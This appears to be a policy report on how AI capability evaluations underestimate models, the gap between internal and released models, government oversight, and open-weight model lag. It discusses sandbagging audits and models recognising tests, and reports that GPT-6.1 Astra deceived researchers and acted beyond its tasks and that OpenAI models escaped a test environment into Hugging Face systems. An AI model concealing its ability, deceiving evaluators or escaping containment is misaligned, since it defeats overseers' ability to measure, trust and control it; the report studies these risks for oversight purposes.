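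Letting models submit again raised scores on all five tests, by between 6.4 and 17.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the harness showed the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. In both cases, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores on most of the tests fell. Counting any correct answer is fair for hacking, because a hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, but it is too generous for users who can't tell which of a dozen answers is right, such as a patient who asks for a diagnosis.

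### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

AISI has also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of a plateau. These gains required no special technical skill from the person running the models.

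In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens per attempt. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview therefore either matched GPT-5.5 or succeeded twice as often, depending on the checkpoint.

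Ten attempts are too few to make the increase from 3 to 6 convincing by itself. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, chance alone would divide the successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The industrial attack result makes a real improvement more likely, because the newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of the frontier. The model itself had changed, so this isn't an elicitation gap, but an official who knew only the April result would still have underestimated the supplier.

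In April, AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that the newer checkpoint's performance levelled off before that limit, at an average that was high but short of all 32 steps. More tokens in the same harness would therefore probably add little, though a better harness might help.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The score is a lower bound on ability in this simulation, and real networks may be much harder to attack.

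When AISI estimates time horizons for hacking, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledges that this understates their ability. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. With the limit, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task every time once AISI removed the limit. Results with the limit are useful for measuring progress over time, but judging how dangerous a model could be requires results without it.

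### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules without instructions. A model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long.

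OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary, which is called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the organisation that runs the test soon found a similar effect with another model.

That organisation, ARC Prize, published GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of less public games in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes down, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Both scores date from the same day, so the model had not improved in between.

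The two figures are the best results from each harness, at different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, a gap of 36 points. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of 80 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter's best result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard harness.

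The 99.9% figure is the better lower bound on what Astra can do in these games. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same interface. It also thinks that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings in its own products. A buyer who will use Astra through OpenAI's interface should probably follow OpenAI's advice, while anyone ranking companies needs results from comparable harnesses. Even a shared harness may not treat all models equally, since deleting the reasoning could hurt a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning.

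News coverage soon mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but the 99.9% also reflects the harness's contribution.

### Recovering ability that researchers have hidden

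A better harness shows that the old one missed some ability, but not how much the new one still misses. Some researchers therefore hide a known amount of ability in a model and then try to recover it. They train the model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. They measure what the model can do with the password, then test whether someone without it can get the same result.

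Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover a hidden ability. It could also recover hidden abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. They warned that the method may fail when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any available person.

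*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true ability on a test. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model from Meta, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to find those two. After 160 person-hours of prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal workings, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test fully restored the hidden ability, which prompts had not done reliably.

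The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. A standard test can therefore also miss ability in a model that isn't concealing anything. The experiment had one team of testers and ten models, including those in a trial round, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also think that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

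Later work addressed the worry that Greenblatt and colleagues had raised about demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, by Emil Ryd and colleagues, used supervisors less capable than the model. The researchers first trained the model on the supervisor's demonstrations, then rewarded it for answers the supervisor judged good. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that this recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was very weak. Neither step worked reliably alone. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, a model that can distinguish training from real use can perform well in training and still underperform afterwards.

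These methods also require permission to train the model. A government or buyer that can only send prompts to a supplier's server is in much the same position as Taylor's testers in the first round, when they did worst. It may have even less access, since those testers could examine the models' internal workings.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means that if it sees one test and one real conversation, it rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI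 and Google did better than its predecessors, so the problem is probably growing.

Models sometimes mention that they are being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These figures are lower bounds on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal workings. Li and colleagues treat scores from direct questions as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can tell the difference when asked may never consider it during a test. This assumes that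 the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's score. If the model recognises the test and then underperforms, its score is still a lower bound on its ability, but further below it. If it uses that recognition to cheat, its score can exceed its real ability and is no longer a lower bound. Awareness is a worse problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, because good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often said that it was being tested.

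None of these figures shows how often models on sale underperform on purpose. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, and Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform. In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues thought that the models then available probably couldn't hide deliberate underperformance from basic monitoring. Models have improved since then, so that judgement may be out of date. For now, there is much better evidence that tests miss ability because of small budgets and poor harnesses than because models underperform on purpose.

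### No upper bound, and no view of models out of reach

An experiment can show that one method draws out more ability than another, but not that no better method exists. When a model's score stops rising with more tokens, this shows only that more tokens no longer help in that harness. Taylor and colleagues could say that they had recovered a model's full ability only because their own colleagues had hidden it and had the password, and ordinary models have no such password.

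Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model's measured ability reaches the level they consider dangerous. The experiments don't show how large the buffer should be. Larger budgets added 0.3 points on one test and almost 12 on another, and a new harness added between 36 and 80 points on ARC-AGI-3.

Testers also need access to the model. AISI could test both checkpoints of Mythos Preview because Anthropic provided them. If a developer keeps a model internal, outsiders can't reliably estimate its ability by adding a typical gap to the best public score, because the gap depends on the task and the newest models often gain most from better testing.

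Developers have the same difficulty with each other's models. OpenAI found the settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score because it was puzzled by its own model's result, and it had much less reason to look for settings that would help a rival's model. If a company tests its own models with a carefully chosen harness and its rivals' models with a generic one, it will probably overestimate its lead.

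## Models that developers have not released

Outsiders usually learn of an unreleased model only later, from an announcement, a leak or an accident. Some of these cases have dates, which people have combined with a good deal of guesswork to estimate how far the best existing models are ahead of the best ones on sale.

### How long models stayed hidden

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives dates for two OpenAI models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and largest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. By November 2023 at the latest, OpenAI also had the work that became o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, which it released ten months later, in September 2024. Both systems were probably cruder at the earlier dates than at release, so these figures overstate how long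 the finished models stayed hidden.

OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it four months later, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using it, but offered the model only to selected customers. Some information about the model had already come out in March 2026 because Anthropic had misconfigured the system that manages its web pages, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models.

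GPT-6.1 Astra became known because OpenAI decided not to launch it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned an October release. People expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

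OpenAI still released the rest of the GPT-6.1 family. It lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as having near-Astra intelligence, under 29 September, the day those two articles appeared. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. On 17 November, seven weeks after the news of the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In a document published the next day, OpenAI described its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, Exame reported. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of the shelved model or a different one. If the reports are right, OpenAI had a better model in October than any it was selling.

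Another model became known through an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part.

In November, METR described several unreleased models after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. The public learned of Model 2 three to four months after its training ended. METR also mentions a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released and that stayed out of public view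 for about four years.

### Two months, two and a half, or six

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimated in July 2026 that the best internal models had been about two months ahead of the public frontier early in the year. It offers no calculation, but it attributes a delay of this size to the weeks that staff need after training a model to teach it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks.

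Buck reached 2.5 months differently. He asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to show him before he valued it as much as a job at a leading AI company, counting only information that would help him make AI go well. His estimate therefore covers much more than model capabilities. He thinks the most valuable private information is about how companies train models to behave safely and what goes wrong when they try. He ranks knowledge of capabilities second because companies now tend to release models soon after they finish testing them.

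The two figures are therefore similar mostly by coincidence. One is a lead in capability, and the other is the value of everything an employee learns. Buck also knows more than most outsiders because he regularly talks to researchers at these companies, so a job inside would probably teach him less than it would teach a procurement official who reads only published rankings. He says his figure is close to the median view of the company staff he asked, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

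Some people in online discussions also put internal models six months ahead of released ones, mostly as an assumption. Others object that internal models are sometimes several months ahead on particular tests, such as mathematics, but not in general. Nobody in these discussions has measured the gap.

Another set of guesses gives a rough figure for the internal lead. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an outsider's account of the situation at the start of April, puts the 80% time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour and that of the best internal models at a bit below two hours, a gap of slightly less than one doubling. The UK government has estimated that abilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. If the 80% time horizon grows at the same pace, the internal lead was less than four months. This figure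 is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but it does measure capability alone.

Even the shortest of these leads is large enough to change a ranking. Epoch AI has measured progress of 14 index points a year. At that rate, two months of progress is about 2.3 points, slightly more than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in June, and six months is 7 points. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates, two months is about 4.7 points and six months is 14.

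Any single figure for a developer's internal lead also hides a lot of variation. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and releases each one three months later. For three months out of every four, its staff have a model one generation ahead of anything it sells, and in the remaining month they have no lead. Estimates made in March and April could therefore be very different even though the company's schedule had not changed.

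The estimates also leave out hidden abilities in models that are already on sale. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions read private code or launch training runs. A company can therefore do things with a released model that its customers can't, particularly in areas such as hacking, where public versions refuse much of the work.

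OpenAI has published one direct measurement of an unreleased model. Pachocki's figures measure how well its base models predict unseen text, and lower is better. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.80 for recent models, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that better reasoning doesn't improve the figure and that nobody knows the lowest value a perfect model could reach, so progress will appear to slow as models get near it. The gap is good evidence that OpenAI has a stronger base model than the one it sells, but it doesn't show how many months ahead that model is.

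Statements by executives are weaker evidence. *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that on 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He was speaking at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, which sells OpenAI's models, and would have had reason to say something similar in any year.

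### Whether the gap is growing

Buck expects competition to shorten the gap for now. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for seven months because no competitor was close. Its lead has since shrunk, and he doubts that it could hold back a leading model for that long again without losing customers to a rival that released first.

The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give their best models to selected defenders before selling them to everyone. Safety problems may also delay releases. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic told her that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. That kind of delay would tend to shorten the gap, because a model developed later has less time to get ahead of the public ones.

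Buck also describes how the competitive pressure could disappear. If a company's internal models speed up its own research, it may get so far ahead that it no longer needs to release them. It could then reserve its best models mainly for building better ones, and sell weaker products to everyone else.

Some evidence now supports the first half of this argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but is very unsure of that share. In April, *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that AI was making progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast in total as it would otherwise be. Some of the difference may be real change over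 six months, but a well-informed outsider could easily have underestimated what was happening inside.

METR trusted staff members' own impressions less. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because staff had answered quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

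Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is obvious only if one includes the unreleased models. With public models alone, someone could say that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The numbers support him only weakly. An earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest internal models was already 1.7, well inside METR's interval, so the internal models make the acceleration clearer but aren't the only sign of it.

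None of this shows that a company with faster research will hold its models back, which is the second half of Buck's argument. If the leading companies all accelerate together, none of them gains a secure lead, and competition keeps pushing them to release. But the same delay before release would then mean a larger gap between internal and public models. At double the pace, a two-month delay would create as large a gap as a four-month delay did before.

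The dates of past cases can't settle the matter, although the delays appear to have fallen from seven and ten months to four months and then one. The delays begin and end at different events, such as the end of pretraining for GPT-4 and the start of internal use for Mythos Preview. The list also leaves out every model that is still secret, which makes recent delays look shorter than they are. A count made in 2023 would have missed Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022, and a count made today would miss any model from this summer that nobody has mentioned yet.

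It would help more if a trusted outsider gave the same tests to a company's best internal and best public models every quarter. If competition controls the gap between them, it should shrink soon after a rival catches up. If research by AI matters more, the leading company's gap should keep growing even when rivals release strong models. If restricted releases explain the gap, it should be large in hacking and biology and small in ordinary office work. The outsider would have to test the models without their safeguards, since otherwise a refusal would look like a lack of ability.

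### What developers know about each other

Employees of one AI company mostly have to wait for news of the others, as the public does. Buck adds that they don't even know everything about their own employer, because companies keep some projects separate. He guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is a bit more than halfway between an outside researcher's and the chief executive's. Rumours provide some of the missing information, and he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another.

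The rumours can be badly wrong. Buck has heard that OpenAI, while keeping secret how it trained models to reason step by step, assumed that its rivals already knew, but they did not. Staff at American companies also seem to have been as surprised as everyone else by the quality of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that anyone could download. Companies can also hold the same secret. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data before DeepMind published the result, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws.

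A company that compares its internal model with a rival's public one will overestimate its lead, even if it tests both fairly:

true lead = apparent lead − rival's internal lead over its own public model

Suppose a company's unreleased model scores 5 index points above the best model its rival sells. If the rival has an unreleased model 3 points better than the one it sells, the company's true lead is 2 points. If the rival's unreleased model is 7 points better, the company is 2 points behind without knowing it. Comparing the two companies' best public models gives about the right gap if each company's unreleased model is ahead of its public one by a similar amount, but neither company can check this.

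In April, *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's best internal models helped engineers more than OpenAI's did. It said that even Anthropic's public models might be better for this purpose than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, OpenAI customers who also bought from Anthropic would have had better engineering tools than OpenAI's own staff. It also guessed that Google DeepMind's models were much worse at coding, but that many Google DeepMind staff might be using Anthropic's models.

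### What governments can see

Governments have somewhat better access than rivals do, but most of it depends on a plan to release the model.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Not clearly |
| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Not clearly |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through summaries of risk |
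| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is, and the code applies to companies that sign it | Partly, through general policy documents |

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the America First Policy Institute, the order sets up a voluntary framework for the government to test powerful models for up to 30 days before a developer releases them to other trusted partners. The NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a secret set of tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. The order therefore covers restricted releases as well as public ones. But if the internal lead is two months and the government gets the last 30 days, the developer's staff will have had the model for about a month before government testing starts.

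A model that a developer never plans to release has no such 30-day period. The order mentions working with developers to determine whether models "under development" qualify, but does not make clear whether officials may test them at that stage. The institute also points out that the government knows little about Safe Superintelligence, a company started by an OpenAI co-founder, because the company has never released a model. The June export controls on Anthropic did not help with unreleased models either, since they named two models and not their successors.

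The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government's main contact with AI companies for testing. In August 2024, its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Like the order, the agreements are voluntary. Because they refer to public release, they do not clearly entitle officials to access a model that the company does not release.

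California's SB 53 goes further. It requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects some employees who raise concerns. Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses. The law applies to models that a company uses "extensively" inside but doesn't define the word, the state receives summaries and not the underlying test results, and nobody independent checks them. If a company finishes a model just after sending a summary, the state may not hear of it for almost three months, by which time a typical model would already be on sale. The summaries are therefore most useful for models that stay internal much longer.

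New York's RAISE Act will have similar rules on internal use and will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it will also require developers to register, so the state will at least know which companies to ask.

The EU's rules are less clear. The AI Act exempts research and development that takes place before a company puts a system on the market or into service. But the Act defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use, so the exemption may or may not cover a model that staff use every day. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they have to report its capabilities in detail only when they release it outside the company. For an internal model, European officials may get little more than a description of the company's safety policy.

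A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights, but it would enforce its rules only once a model leaves the developer's hands. Kwon and Casper also note that officials would need to know which company to ask, which is difficult when an internal model gives no outward sign that it exists.

### Proposed remedies

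Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins. In both fields, regulators can see what is happening before the public is exposed. The America First Policy Institute proposes three options for similar oversight of AI, all of which would apply to any model that matches or beats the company's previous best on the government's secret tests, whatever its stage of development.

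Its simplest option is to read the executive order as already covering such models. That would need no new law, but companies could still refuse, and the tests cover only hacking. Developers also improve internal models continuously, so nearly every new version might count as the company's best and trigger a notice. Officials would either receive a constant stream of them or have to set a minimum improvement, and a company could then stay just below that minimum for a while.

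The government would learn the most by requiring companies to give several agencies access to their unreleased models. The institute argues that if a foreign state stole a model the government had never seen, that state could have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. But each additional user gives thieves another way to reach the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The institute doesn't say which law would let the president impose the requirement.

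The remaining option is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their internal models' test scores, known weaknesses and computing power use. Because the figures would come from the companies' own tests, they would be lower bounds that officials couldn't easily check. Even so, this looks like the best trade-off of the three. It exposes much less than direct access does, and after a year or two it would provide enough measurements to tell whether the gap is growing.

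Outside reviewers could check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of such a review. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal data and interviews with staff, and let it reach its own conclusions. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

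Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable objection to publishing how a model was trained. It is a much weaker reason to hide how well the model performs, and OpenAI has published some of its own performance figures. The objection also doesn't apply in the same way to a confidential report to a regulator.

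*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a more modest proposal that companies could adopt on their own. They would list all their internal models, including versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Any that posed more risk than the company's best public model would get stronger protection against theft by default. According to the essay, current security is roughly good enough to stop criminal gangs but not the most capable states.

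OpenAI already accepts part of this. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or are likely to reach, its "Critical" level of danger, whether or not it releases them. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had placed no model at that level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for hacking, so the rule now has practical consequences. But the rule works only for models that someone has tested or made a forecast about, and the essay warns that companies may never test some of the versions they use only internally.

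## How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

A lag in months is the time between the dates on which the leader and the follower reached the same level of ability. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores, on 20 January 2025. On those tests, DeepSeek was 130 days behind, or 4.3 months.

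The trailing models in these calculations are mostly open-weight or Chinese, and the two groups largely overlap. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the top of its index since 2023, and that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lag for one group is therefore roughly the lag for the other. Published estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

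### How the method changes the answer

On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The frontier first passed that score with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Using a threshold of 150 instead would mean counting from GPT-5, in August 2025, which gives a lag of more than eight months. Both calculations are correct, and they differ by more than three months because the top score stayed close to 150 for that long before Gemini 3 Pro.

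The lag also grows every day that the follower releases nothing, so Epoch calculated it for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch also redrew its benchmark results at random many times and refitted the index each time. It treated an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. The average lag is four months by this rule, and six months if the open model's score has to be higher outright.

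The 5% rule is generous to the follower, because a model can lose 95% of the redraws and still count as level. It also favours models that few people have tested, because their scores have wide margins of error and so they beat the leader in more redraws than a well-tested model of the same ability would. Epoch's average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points is six to seven months of progress. A buyer who wants to know how old a closed model must be before an open one can replace it should probably use the six-month figure.

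The rule also affects Epoch AI's older estimates. In October 2025 it put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at three months. Its study of Chinese models, over nearly the same years, found an average lag of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Some of the difference is real, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. But the study of Chinese models also required a score within 1 point of the leader's, which is harder to meet than the 5% rule.

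The choice of tests can matter even more. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks separated nine public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from eight private ones. For each test, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open model reached each one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both sets, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

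The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve slightly degraded versions. Some of the tests also aren't fully private, such as FrontierMath, where OpenAI had access to problems, which could have raised closed models' scores. But these faults would have to be large to explain a four-month difference.

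The lag also varies by kind of work. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, perform about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap was 6 to 10 months. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap for open models generally at 4 to 8 months, using other organisations' data.

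Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports the institute's hacking results in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were about eight and a half months and five months older. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly better than their scores suggest. People who defend networks seem to have about half a year between a closed model learning to attack in some way and anyone being able to download a model that can do the same.

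### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested Chinese models since 2025 and announced its first results that September in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). In November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) judged the most capable Chinese model at its release. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5's 86.9%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0%, far below GPT-5's 73.5% and no better than a DeepSeek model from August.

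The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026, was the first of these to state a lag in months. CAISI (2026) ran nine tests in five fields and committed itself to the tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion. It ran the model on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Then it combined the results with a formula similar to Epoch's, giving each of the five fields equal weight. These are some of the scores, in percent:

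| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, mostly private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (science, public) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |

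Three estimates of V4 Pro's lag, all published in the same spring, range from about two months to about eight. The model nearly keeps up on the well-known public tests but falls far behind on the others. Overall, CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose would place it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. However, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of approximately 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, which is quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

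Statistical error explains little of this. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 22% of the time. If V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, American models gained that 460-point lead in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's 28-point margin of error for V4 Pro equals about two weeks of progress, while the choice of tests changed the estimated lag by six months.

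CAISI's choices are open to fair objections. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it alone decides a fifth of the overall score. The token budgets were small, at 1 million weighted tokens for hacking and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, which can hide ability in any of the models. CAISI is also an agency of a government that wants American companies to lead, but it published results that favoured DeepSeek too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

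In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of just over four months, and the British institute got the same result. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

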